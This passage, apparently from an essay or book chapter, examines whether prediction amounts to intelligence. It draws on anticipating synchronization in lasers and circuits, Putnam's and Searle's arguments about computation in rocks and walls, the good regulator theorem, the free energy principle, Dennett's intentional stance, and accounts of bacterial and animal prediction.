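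A few lines of arithmetic can do the same thing. *A universal negative group delay filter for the prediction of band-limited signals* (Voss, 2017) describes a filter with fixed weights. In its smallest form, each new output is 2.5 times the present signal, minus the last output, minus half the output before that. Suppose a signal has been rising by 1 at each step and has reached 10, and the last two outputs were 9.8 and 8.8. The new output is 25 − 9.8 − 4.4 = 10.8, which is where the signal will be 0.8 of a step later if it keeps rising at the same rate. If the signal levels off at 10 instead, the output was too high.

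Larger versions of the filter predict further ahead, and one that combines 18 past outputs leads the signal by about five steps. The filter works only for signals that fluctuate slowly, because their recent past constrains their near future. It does not have to learn to predict, because its weights depend only on how fast the signal can fluctuate. It will therefore overshoot the thousandth time the signal suddenly levels off, just as it did the first time.

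### Lasers, circuits and brain rhythms

Physicists have produced anticipating synchronization in the laboratory, though the first experiment fits the derivation poorly. It used two diode lasers. A mirror sent light back into one of them, which made its output chaotic. The other had no mirror and went through the same fluctuations first. Stepp and Turvey present this as one-way coupling, but Shahverdiev, Sivaprakasam and Shore, who had all worked on the experiment, report in *Exact Anticipating Synchronization in Bi-Directionally Coupled Time-Delayed Systems* that each laser influenced the other.

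They add that the lead equalled the time light took to travel between the lasers and did not depend on the length of its round trip to the mirror. In the one-way equations, by contrast, the lead comes from the delay in the driver's feedback. Their two-way theory gives exact anticipation only in special cases, such as when the round trip to the mirror takes twice as long as the trip between the lasers. So the experiment shows that a receiver can lead, but it does not confirm the simple one-way derivation.

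An electronic circuit comes closer. In *Real-Time Anticipation of Chaotic States of an Electronic Circuit* (2002), a chaotic circuit with delayed feedback drove a second circuit, which came to match states the first had not yet reached. This worked even with strongly irregular signals, and disturbances had little effect. Chiang, Chen and Liu found in *Experimental synchronization of mutually coupled semiconductor lasers with optoelectronic feedback* that, at particular strengths of feedback and coupling, whether a laser leads or lags can be predicted from the feedback and coupling delays.

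When the delay is in the driven system, there are limits to how far it can run ahead. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, simulated two fading oscillators with a cycle of about 6.3 time units. The driven oscillator responded to its own past at two slightly different delays. When these averaged 0.8 units, it ran ahead of the other. At 1.1 units, both died away without synchronising, and at 1.4 the driven oscillator's swings grew without limit.

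The effect may also occur in the brain. Machado, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of the excitatory feedback in anticipated synchronization and phase bistability*, cite recordings from monkeys and the human scalp in which the receiving area seems to lead the sending one. They simulated two groups of 500 neurons, A and B, with a strong connection from A to B and a weaker one back. When the connection back was very weak, B's activity peaked before A's. As they strengthened it, the two peaks first coincided, and then B's came after A's. With weaker inhibition inside B, the pair could also switch spontaneously between B leading and B lagging.

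Leading a signal is weak evidence of forecasting it when the signal has a regular rhythm. In one of these simulations, both groups, A and B, peaked about every 125 milliseconds. If B peaks 10 milliseconds before A, it also peaks 115 milliseconds after A's previous peak, so B could just as easily be following A after a delay. A chaotic signal is a stricter test because it does not repeat, so a long lag cannot be mistaken for a short lead.

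### Whether coupling counts as prediction

Stepp and Turvey distinguish between weak and strong anticipation. Anticipation is weak if it comes from a model that the system consults, and strong if it comes from the way the system is physically connected to what it anticipates. The terms don't refer to how well either works.

Their everyday example is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. He could estimate its speed and angle, work out where it will land, and run there, which would be weak anticipation. Or he could watch the ball and run so that its image keeps rising at a steady rate. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind him and he should back up. If it slows down, he should run forward. A player who keeps the rate steady gets to where the ball comes down without working out where that is. On this account, the player and the ball form one system, and the anticipation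 belongs to that whole system.

Stepp and Turvey trace the older, opposing view to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that organisms carry a "small scale model" of reality in their heads, and to Robert Rosen, who argued in 1985 that a system can anticipate only if it contains a predictive model of itself and its inputs. The driven laser does not meet that standard. Schomaker (2004), in *Anticipation in cybernetic systems*, accepts that simple mechanisms can produce complicated behaviour but argues that this is no reason to give up representations. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, disagrees, because many animals that behave in anticipation of events seem too simple to have models of themselves.

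Stepp and Turvey count coupling as a kind of anticipation but are less consistent about calling it prediction. They define strong anticipation as prediction of the future without a model, yet elsewhere they contrast a coupled system with "a predicting device" and refer to "prediction-like outcomes". Their equations refer only to present and past states, and the future appears only in the solution, y(t) = x(t + d). Even so, they find counterparts to mistaken prediction and surprise. In one simulation, the chaotic driver abruptly changed course and the oscillator following it went badly wrong. They write that the change "fools" the oscillator.

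One way to tell whether a system has a model is to cut it off from what it anticipates. An astronomer can shut the observatory and still work out when next year's eclipses will occur. In the first pair of equations, by contrast, y would decay to zero if its input stopped. Many living things keep up a daily rhythm in constant darkness or constant light, which suggests they carry a model of the day.

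Stepp and Turvey reply that their simulated driven systems also keep time for a while after losing their driver and then drift away from it. Real rhythms often fade as well. In chickens kept under constant red light, for example, the rhythms of heart rate, movement and body temperature fall out of step. But in the simulations, how long the driven system kept time depended on how closely its parameters matched the driver's. This gives the other side some support, since a part that keeps time with an absent driver because it resembles the driver is close to what most people would call a model.

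Coupling can therefore meet most of the conditions for forecasting. The driven system is distinct from its driver, reaches each state first, responds to the driver throughout and, in the version with the delayed comparison, reduces its own mismatch. But a mismatch between the laboratory lasers is not an error, because one laser's lead over the other has no purpose that would make any timing wrong.

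In a sleeping body, by contrast, core temperature and the hormone cortisol both rise in the hours before waking, and cortisol starts earlier and climbs faster. These rises prepare the body for the day, so they would be mistimed if they happened at midnight. An engineer could also give the laser's lead a purpose by wiring the leading laser to an alarm. It seems reasonable to call a lead a forecast if something depends on it, even if there is no model, and to call it only a lead otherwise.

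### Tide tables and planetary models

Printed tables and brass machines raise the opposite difficulty, because their forecasts plainly have a purpose but the devices do very little. Suppose a tide table gives high water in a harbour as 4.2 metres at ten past two next Thursday. The entry is distinct from the tide, was printed months before it, and can be wrong. The sea rises by roughly a centimetre for each hectopascal that air pressure falls, so a deep storm on Thursday could add 40 centimetres. The table would still give 4.2 metres, because changes in the weather or the sea cannot alter a printed entry.

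An orrery is a mechanical model of the planets. Its brass planets turn on geared arms, and anyone who cranks it forward to a chosen date can read off where Jupiter will be. Unlike the table, it has parts that correspond to the planets and move as they do, so it gives positions that its maker never worked out. Suppose a 7-tooth wheel that turns once for each year drives Jupiter's 83-tooth wheel. The brass Jupiter then takes 11.857 years to go round, while the real one takes 11.862. After ten circuits, the model is about a degree and a half ahead of the real planet. Someone has to notice this and cut new wheels, because the orrery has no way to take in observations of Jupiter.

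Stepp and Turvey quote the philosopher Ronald Giere's pattern for statements about models: "S uses X to represent W for the purposes P." For example, a harbour pilot (S) uses a tide table (X) to represent the tides (W) for the purpose of getting a ship over a sandbar (P). If everyone who could read the table disappeared, its numbers would still match the tides, but a wrong number would no longer be a mistake for anyone.

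The table's predictions therefore belong to the people who made it. They gathered the measurements, and next year's figures would not improve without further work from them. The orrery is a mixed case because it carries out the last step of the calculation, but its maker supplied the evidence and has to supply any corrections.

A computer could replace the table. It would read a tide gauge and a barometer, issue a new forecast every hour, compare each forecast with the actual water level, and adjust its settings. Engineers built it and chose what it should forecast, but they may not know what it will forecast for Thursday, and that figure will change with the pressure without their involvement. It makes sense to call this forecast the computer's own, just as a pupil's sums are her own although someone taught her arithmetic. Whether a forecast is a device's own depends on whether the device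 or a person takes in the evidence and deals with the errors, not on whether the device has a maker.

### Forecasting with little or no intelligence

Saying that a system predicts is informative if it means that the system produces an output about a separate event without access to the outcome, and that the output depends on evidence and can be wrong. Stones, lightning and tide tables each fail at least one of these conditions, so learning that a system meets them all rules out such cases. Learning that it also corrects itself rules out more, including the fisherman who uses a fixed rule. In Bayes' rule, such facts can have a likelihood ratio above 1, whereas having a next-state description cannot.

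The harbour computer meets all five conditions, yet few people would call it intelligent. It forecasts the water level in one place and does nothing with its forecasts except display them. It could not use what it has learned to forecast the price of fish or the next word of a sentence. The conditions also do not require accuracy. A computer whose forecasts were usually half a metre out would still be forecasting, provided that it took in the evidence and tried to correct itself.

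A defender of the sufficiency thesis can accept all of this, because the thesis requires accuracy and the predictive definition also requires range. But since forecasting alone takes only a gauge, a barometer and some arithmetic, the intelligence has to come from the accuracy and range, or from whatever a system needs to achieve them.

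## Predictions that an observer reads into a system

The harbour computer forecasts the tide only because some of its voltages stand for water levels. Its engineers decided which ones when they built it. Nobody decided what the states of a brain or a rock stand for, so anyone who says that a brain or a rock makes predictions has to interpret its states. The interpretation may describe something the system really does, or the observer may have read the prediction into it. Philosophers have argued about this mainly in terms of computation, asking what makes an object run one program and not another, and most of their arguments also apply to prediction.

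### The rock and the wall

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a rock warming in the morning sun to show how easily one can read a computation into an object. Suppose the rock passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we let 10 and 12 degrees stand for 0, and 11 and 13 for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just like a device that flips between 0 and 1 at every step. With a different mapping, we can also read a weather forecast into the rock. If Leeds had sun on Wednesday and rain on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, we can let 12 degrees stand for sun and the other temperatures for rain, and the forecast is right on all four days.

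In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a general argument. He claimed that every ordinary object open to outside influences realises every finite automaton, a device, such as Turing's wheel, with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the steps. Putnam takes an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and follows an object, say a rock, for seven minutes from noon. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. The collections of physical states it passes through in each minute, s1 to s7, therefore do not overlap. Putnam defines A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6", so the rock goes through ABABABA. We can treat any other automaton without inputs the same way,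 by assigning each minute's physical states to the state the automaton would be in at that time.

Many people who think a computer could have a mind hold that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, their view implies that the rock has a mind, so Putnam concluded that the view was wrong. A rock does not answer questions, so he made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any object that produces the right outputs for its inputs realises every automaton that would produce the same outputs, whatever happens in between.

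Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so by the textbook definition the wall was running WordStar. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle's deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. Pigeons that peck in the right order could make up a computer, because all that matters is that somebody can treat the pecks as 0s and 1s. Nobody proposes to make a carburettor out of pigeons, because engineers define carburettors by their physical effects. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that this wouldn't help because the 0s and 1s would still come from an observer.

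### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. An automaton's table gives the next state for every state, including those that a particular run never reaches. The rock does not reliably follow the table even for the transitions it makes. It went from 11 degrees to 12 because the sun was on it, and under a cloud it might have stayed at 11, although the table still requires a 0 to follow the 1. If the table has further states C and D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

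Putnam tried to show that each state of the rock determines the next. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the next state from the present one and everything that reaches the rock's surface in the meantime. Chalmers objects that this being is using information about the next minute to predict what will happen in that minute.

The rock's weather forecast has the same flaw. Whoever wrote the key had to know Thursday's weather before deciding what 13 degrees would stand for. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected to Putnam's mappings on these grounds in 1996, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The person who builds such a mapping starts with the computation and then divides the object's states to fit it, so that person has done all the computing. Anderson and Piccinini, whose 2024 book the encyclopedia also describes, exclude the rock for a different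 reason. They require that we can learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a physical state as from the digit it stands for. We can learn more from a temperature of 12 degrees than from the digit 0, because the temperature also shows that the rock has reached the second 0 in the series.

After finding faults in Putnam's argument, Chalmers tries to repair it. He considers an object that contains a clock, meaning any part that runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the automaton's run from its starting state. With the dial at 2, they stand for the run from a state that the first run missed, and so on until every state is covered. Every transition in the automaton's table would then happen if the object were in the corresponding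 state. Most physical objects probably contain such a clock and dial, so they realise every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They follow a fixed sequence, like a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if events had gone differently.

Automata with inputs are harder to match, because the object must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. But Chalmers finds that a simple machine can still implement a complicated one. For example, one machine might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the simple machine has a dial and a record of all its inputs, it implements the complicated one, because each possible record can stand for whatever state the complicated machine would have reached.

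To close the loophole, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into components and requires each to correspond to a separate region of the object, with the regions affecting one another according to the table. The trick with records then works only if every region records the contents of all the others. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers admits that his definition would wrongly count a system of this size as an implementation, but he thinks such a system is probably physically impossible.

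*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states the automaton passes through. Chalmers could accept this, since he had already said that a videotape of his life might go through the same series of states as he did without being a cognitive system. He and Bishop disagree about whether transitions that never happen can matter to what a system is. This question is hard to answer for conscious experience, because it seems odd that cutting an idle connection in someone's brain could change what they are feeling. It is much easier for forecasting, because sensitivity to evidence, like the fisherman's to his barometer, already depends on transitions that did not happen.

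### What the decoding contributes

Even when an object gets every transition right, an observer may be able to choose among several readings of it, though the object's behavior limits the choice. For example, an electronic gate might have two input wires and an output voltage that is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes "or". But no assignment of digits to the voltages on each wire will make it compute whether the inputs differ. That would require one output for two of the four input combinations and the other output for the remaining two, whereas this gate gives the same output for three of them.

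Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call such an assignment a decoding map. People who design computers choose the map in advance, but nobody has chosen one for a brain, a cell or an ant colony. Wolpert and Korbel define what a map must achieve. Let g be the rule of an abstract machine, f the rule that the physical object follows, and φ(y) the set of physical states that stand for the machine's state y. The object emulates the machine if, for every y and all times t and t′,

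f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

The condition means that if the object starts in any physical state that stands for y and runs for a while, it ends in a state that stands for whatever y leads to. This must hold for every y, so matching a single run is not enough. Many objects still meet the condition for several machines, and some for infinitely many, so Wolpert and Korbel ask for the whole set of machines that an object emulates. Korbel says in the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* (2026) that with an explicit map, one can state what a particular system computes. For a network of chemical reactions, the input might be the starting concentrations and the output the final ones.

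A map can also do the computing itself. A "multiplying machine" could consist of a dial and an instruction to turn it to the product of two numbers. The dial would show the right answer, but only because the user worked it out. Wolpert and Korbel observe that people nearly always tacitly assume that the map does no serious computation. They suggest enforcing this by limiting the time or memory used for encoding and decoding, for instance to growth no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

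Such a limit would not rule out the rock's weather key, which is quick to apply because it already contains the answers. We also need Copeland's requirement that the map be in place before the results are known. A language model meets both requirements. The list that pairs token numbers with pieces of words is easy to use, and developers fix it before the model processes a new text, so the list cannot be what makes the model's predictions accurate.

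### What a thermostat believes

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setpoint, say 20 degrees, and turns on the heating if the room is colder. An engineer would call 20 degrees the target, but an observer could also call it the thermostat's prediction. If the room is at 17 degrees, the prediction is off by 3, and the thermostat corrects the error by heating the room until the prediction comes true. The subtraction and the heater's behavior are the same under either description.

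Suppose someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, and a room with its thermostat set to 20 degrees stays at 15 until morning. A forecaster who kept predicting 20 would be ignoring the evidence. The thermostat should stay set to 20, because its owner still wants the room at that temperature. Its setpoint therefore doesn't depend on evidence as a forecast should, and "prediction" here just means a goal.

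The thermostat might still have beliefs about the room. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows this only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

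The model is a deterministic system that moves in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state together determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses, and the agent changes its own state in response. The agent may be unable to observe everything about its environment. The observer chooses a good set, G, of the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combinations, R, inside G that the system never leaves once it is there.

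For each state x of the agent, the observer then reads off a belief, which is the set of environment states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. Each minute, after the temperature changes, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 19 degrees or below and off if it is at 20 or above. The thermostat succeeds if the room stays between 19 and 22 degrees. One possible R contains only two combinations, heater on at 19 and heater off at 20, because each leads to the other. On this reading, the thermostat believes that the room is at exactly 19 whenever the heater is on and at exactly 20 whenever it is off.

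The observer could instead let R include every starting point from which the room stays in range. The thermostat then believes that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 when it is off. These vaguer beliefs also change as a sensible person's would. If the heater is off and the room is at 20, 21 or 22, a minute later the room must be at 19, 20 or 21. If the thermostat then senses that the room is warm, only 20 and 21 remain possible, and its new belief includes both. If it senses that the room is cold, only 19 remains, and its new belief, "19, 20 or 21", includes that. The definition lets an agent forget details in this way, as long as its new belief includes every possibility consistent with its old belief and what it senses.

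By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, for a given G and R, exactly when the beliefs an observer reads off from R update consistently, always fall within the goals read off from G, and can be satisfied in at least one state. The proof mostly translates statements about G and R into statements about goals and beliefs. For example, "the system never leaves R" means that every environment state the agent now thinks possible leads to one it will think possible at the next step.

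Two observers can therefore ascribe different beliefs to the same thermostat, and both be right by the theorem's standard. Virgo and colleagues accept this, since an observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it, and they think none of these seems to be an inherent property of the system. But the system determines whether the chosen interpretation is consistent. If someone crossed the thermostat's wires so that it heated a warm room and let a cold one cool, no R would exist, and nobody could interpret it as a successful regulator of that room.

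The model an observer ascribes to a system may also be trivial. A doorstop that does its job is a good regulator with only one state. The belief ascribed to it is that the situation is somewhere in R, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and narrows her beliefs as she eliminates suspects. They expect many systems to lie between these extremes and say that much work remains on what makes a model non-trivial.

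Conant and Ashby thought their theorem made it pointless to design a regulator without first building a model, a conclusion that Virgo and colleagues do not draw from their own theorem. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, are more hopeful about the older theorem and use it to explain how learning systems might use world models. But if even a doorstop counts as having a model, regulating well is not evidence that a system has a rich model.

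### Free energy and the steam engine

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, describes living things in similar terms. An animal survives by staying within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. If we give it a model in which these states are probable and others are not, staying alive means keeping down the log loss of what it senses. That loss is often too hard to compute, because the calculation has to take in every possible hidden cause of the sensations. Variational free energy is a more manageable substitute:

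F = −ln P(o) + D

Here o is what the animal senses, and D measures how far its guess about the hidden causes is from the answer Bayes' rule gives. Since D is never negative, the log loss never exceeds F, so an animal that keeps F low also keeps its log loss low.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of inference with someone who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all melons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe ones and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound resonant. A resonant knock then has a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, and Bayes' rule gives an 80 per cent chance that the melon is ripe. If the shopper hears the knock but still thinks the chances are even, D is about 0.22 and the free energy about 0.92. Revising the estimate to 80 per cent reduces D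 to zero and the free energy to 0.69. To lower it further, the shopper would have to act to change what there is to sense, as a cold lizard does when it moves into the sun. The principle thus treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy.

Critics of the principle complain that it is too easy to satisfy. For example, we can credit the coffee cooling in a room at 20 degrees with a forecast of its own temperature, a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of one degree. The log loss of this forecast is half the square of the distance from 20, plus a constant. Without the constant, it is 60²/2 = 1,800 when the coffee is at 80 degrees and 54²/2 = 1,458 a minute later, at 74. Because the forecast involves no hidden causes, the log loss is also the free energy, and it falls every minute. We could say that the coffee expects to be at room temperature and acts to make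 this true, but this again adds nothing to the rule for cooling.

Researchers have treated the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, the same way. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains how it works. The engine turns an upright spindle with two metal balls attached. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and, through a linkage, close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A computer doing this job would first measure the speed, but the governor's parts just push and pull on one another. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of control without representations.

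In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg nevertheless wrote equations in which the governor has a model of the engine and reduces its prediction errors by "perceiving" and "acting". They meant this partly as a warning. They argued that the model is a description useful to an observer, not an explicit representation inside the governor. If virtually any system can be described this way, describing the brain this way may explain little about cognition, though the mathematics can still be useful for building models.

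*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. A governor *is* a model of its environment to an outside observer. A brain that generates expectations about its senses and corrects them *has* a model, which may allow it to imagine things that are not happening. The paper also proposes a test: we can reasonably say that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions that we would not have made without it. The coffee's supposed forecast fails the test because it gives only the temperatures that the cooling rule already gave.

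Reading predictions into a system also requires a boundary, because a forecast has to be distinct from the event it is about. Free energy theorists often draw this boundary with a Markov blanket, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning with probabilities. Bruineberg and colleagues explain it with a house alarm that responds to movement and sometimes to power surges. A burglar or a cat may cause the movement, and a neighbour phones the owner if she hears the alarm. Once the owner knows about the burglar, the cat, the surge and the alarm, the neighbour's call gives no further information about whether anything moved. Those four variables are the Markov blanket of the movement, but they do not form a physical boundary around it.

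Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind Pearl blankets. They use the name Friston blankets for the physical boundaries that free energy theorists claim to find between organisms and their surroundings. The usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist. Using Friston blankets to say where a mind ends also requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

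Some commentators on the article wanted it to go further. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what the principle's supporters want even if we accepted them. *There is no “inference within a model”* concludes that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether a mind is confined to the head. Spector and Graham (2022) complain that the principle does not identify the large- or small-scale variables needed to understand how a brain works. On the other side, Kiefer and Hohwy challenge the article's view of Markov blankets in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*.

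*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) puts the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system and its surroundings, "in the eye of the beholder", because a creature has to represent its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions. If the beholder is the creature itself, the boundary is more than a convenience for scientists. A thermostat doesn't represent its own boundary, so an engineer can draw the line between it and the room wherever is useful.

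### Dennett's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between the view that beliefs and predictions exist in a system regardless of who observes it and the view that observers make them up. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

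In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that data contain a real pattern if a description shorter than a full list can capture it, even with a few mistakes. By this standard, ascribing beliefs is justified if it predicts behaviour with much less computation than physics would need. As Searle would expect, we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that choice does not determine whether it works. Virgo and colleagues likewise say that the observer supplies the interpretations they describe, but that the patterns that make them possible are real properties of the system.

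A rock has no beliefs by this test. We could say that it thinks it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, as Dennett joked about a lectern, but this only predicts that the rock will stay where it is, which we already expected. Putnam's readings require even more description, because they need a new entry in the key for every step, and they predict nothing beyond the last entry.

Treating a thermostat as wanting a warm room and believing that the room is cold predicts that the heater will come on, whether the thermostat contains a strip of metal or a microchip. Someone who knew nothing about thermostats might give "on" and "off" equal chances, for a log loss of 0.69 per prediction, and ascribing the belief and desire brings this close to zero. But the rule "on at 19 or below, off at 20 or above" does the same and is just as short, so the ascription improves on ignorance and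 physics but not on the design stance. Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest case of a believer, and he saw no magic moment at which more complicated systems start to really represent the world.

Assuming that a chess program wants to win makes its moves much less work to predict. In a position with 30 legal moves, someone who has no idea what the program will do has a log loss of ln 30, or about 3.4. A spectator who assumes that it wants to win, and sees that only one move saves its queen, might give that move a probability of 0.9. If the program plays it, the spectator's loss is about 0.1. Predicting as well from the physical stance would require following the electrical state of an entire computer. Even the design stance would require working through the program's code step by step. Crediting the program with forecasts of its opponent's replies helps further, since it explains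 why the program declines a free pawn when taking it would lose a rook three moves later.

One objection is that the effort saved by the intentional stance depends on who is predicting. Laplace's demon could follow every particle in the computer without effort, so the stance would save it nothing. Dennett answered that the demon could foresee every movement of a man's lips and fingers as he orders shares by telephone, but would not see that countless other movements would have led to the same purchase. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this answer relies on what would have happened in other circumstances.

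A more serious objection is that Dennett's test relies on behaviour, which can be the same in programs that work differently. If one chess program calculated its moves and another looked up the same moves in a table, both would have the same beliefs according to the test. Anyone who thinks that only the first understands the game needs evidence about how each program arrives at its moves.

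## The case for equating intelligence with accurate prediction

Someone who applies Dennett's test can still ask whether a chess program calculates its moves or looks them up. Agüera y Arcas focuses on what a system does, following Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he describes as functionalists. On this view, a function is defined by what it does, and two functions are equivalent if the same inputs give indistinguishable outputs. He imagines an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes. Nothing about carbon atoms makes it a kidney, but a patient who needed a transplant would accept it because it would do a kidney's work.

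If intelligence is also a function, its material does not matter, and we only have to say which function it is. Agüera y Arcas says it is prediction. In 2015 his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, and he told Poggio Lab that neither he nor anyone he knew thought this would lead to general intelligence. He assumed that would need some special structure that nobody had yet found. He changed his mind in 2021 while chatting with LaMDA, a Google language model. It could write short pieces of code that were not in its training data, tell a joke, and explain why the joke was funny. LaMDA had a generic design and a huge amount of text to learn from, so he concluded that no special structure was needed.

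### A bacterium's forecasts

If prediction is intelligence, then anything that predicts has at least a little of it. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, and in Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of his book, he discusses a bacterium looking for food. The bacterium can swim ahead or tumble, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it relies on how often food molecules reach its receptors. In the 1970s the biophysicist Howard Berg and his colleagues showed that bacteria find food by tumbling more often when the concentration is falling and less often when it is rising.

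Agüera y Arcas compares the bacterium's estimate of concentration to a batting average, the proportion of a baseball player's turns at bat that succeed. The average describes the past, but managers use it to predict the next turn. An average over a few turns is mostly noise, while an average over a whole career hides a player's decline. Hank Aaron averaged .305 over his career, but over .350 in 1959 and below .250 at the end. A bacterium that counts molecules faces the same trade-off between a short window and a long one. Its count is useful because it indicates how soon the next molecule is likely to arrive.

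A bacterium also has to account for its own condition and movements. Agüera y Arcas represents everything it needs to know as one joint distribution, P(X, H, O), which gives the probability of every combination of what it senses outside (X), its hidden internal state (H), such as how much food it has stored, and what it does (O). This distribution also determines the probability of any one of these given the others. Suppose that, when molecules are arriving faster, a cell has a 0.8 probability of being well fed a minute later if it swims on and a 0.5 probability if it tumbles. Both probabilities follow from the joint distribution, and comparing them shows that the cell should swim on. Agüera y Arcas calls acting on X to keep H within safe limits "intelligence in its most rudimentary form". Natural selection improves the distribution over generations, because bacteria that predict badly or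 use too much energy on predicting tend to starve.

In this account, however, the bacterium needs more than accurate predictions to stay alive. A cell that predicted its own starvation and then swam away from food would also be right. Agüera y Arcas therefore adds that a fit model gives the highest probability to staying well fed, and that the cell acts to make this prediction come true. That bias towards survival comes from natural selection, not from the accuracy of the predictions.

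### Delay, obstacles and transfer

In 2022 Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University defended a more cautious version of the idea. They argued that we can approximate natural intelligence as accurate prediction. They also argued that we can approximate general intelligence as the ability to strip away the details of a context, find patterns, and carry accurate predictions over to other contexts, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind. By accuracy they mean both trueness and precision. A lion's prediction that prey will come to a waterhole is true if any prey comes. The prediction is more precise if the lion specifically expects antelopes in the morning.

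The first argument is that animals need to predict because they can't react instantly. Nerves take time to carry signals, and muscles take time to move a body. If a lion takes a fifth of a second to respond, an antelope running at 20 metres per second will have moved 4 metres by then, so the lion has to aim at where the antelope is going to be. Any animal whose surroundings change faster than it can react must predict in this way, and more accurate predictions improve its chances of surviving and breeding.

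Their other main argument is that difficult obstacles require more accurate predictions, because only a few actions will overcome them. An antelope can jump over a fallen tree or walk round it, so the accuracy of its predictions about the tree hardly matters. A predator is a harder obstacle because it predicts what the antelope will do. Prey animals evolve escapes that are difficult to anticipate, and their predators must either get better at anticipating them or make the escapes matter less, as lions do when they surround a herd.

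On this view, general intelligence is useful when an animal lives in varied or changing places. Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a study of finches in which city birds were better than country birds at solving problems and at dropping a rule that no longer produced food. Both groups predict their surroundings well enough to live there, so both are intelligent by the first thesis, but the city birds' predictions are less tied to one setting. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, tries out different rhythms on a victim's web until one works on that individual, and it can plan a detour to prey it can no longer see. Since it seems to learn very little, Tjøstheim and Stephens count it as highly intelligent for a spider but narrow.

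Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens give more weight to action in their later paper, *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (2025). They describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which an organism achieves by reducing its uncertainty about a changing environment. In one of their examples, a rat that has learned a maze with two arms stops at the fork, and neurons in its hippocampus fire as if it were already running ahead. Trying out a route this way uses less energy than running down it.

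The arguments from delay and obstacles give good reason to think that animals in changing surroundings need to predict. They do not show that whatever predicts accurately is intelligent, and Tjøstheim and Stephens do not claim that it is. They say "approximated" because they think prediction leaves out parts of intelligence, including self-control, motivation, creativity and practical skill. They also set aside the anticipation that Stepp and Turvey find in coupled systems, arguing that coupling weakens over longer periods. The sufficiency thesis needs a different kind of support, some of which comes from mathematics.

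### Prediction as compression

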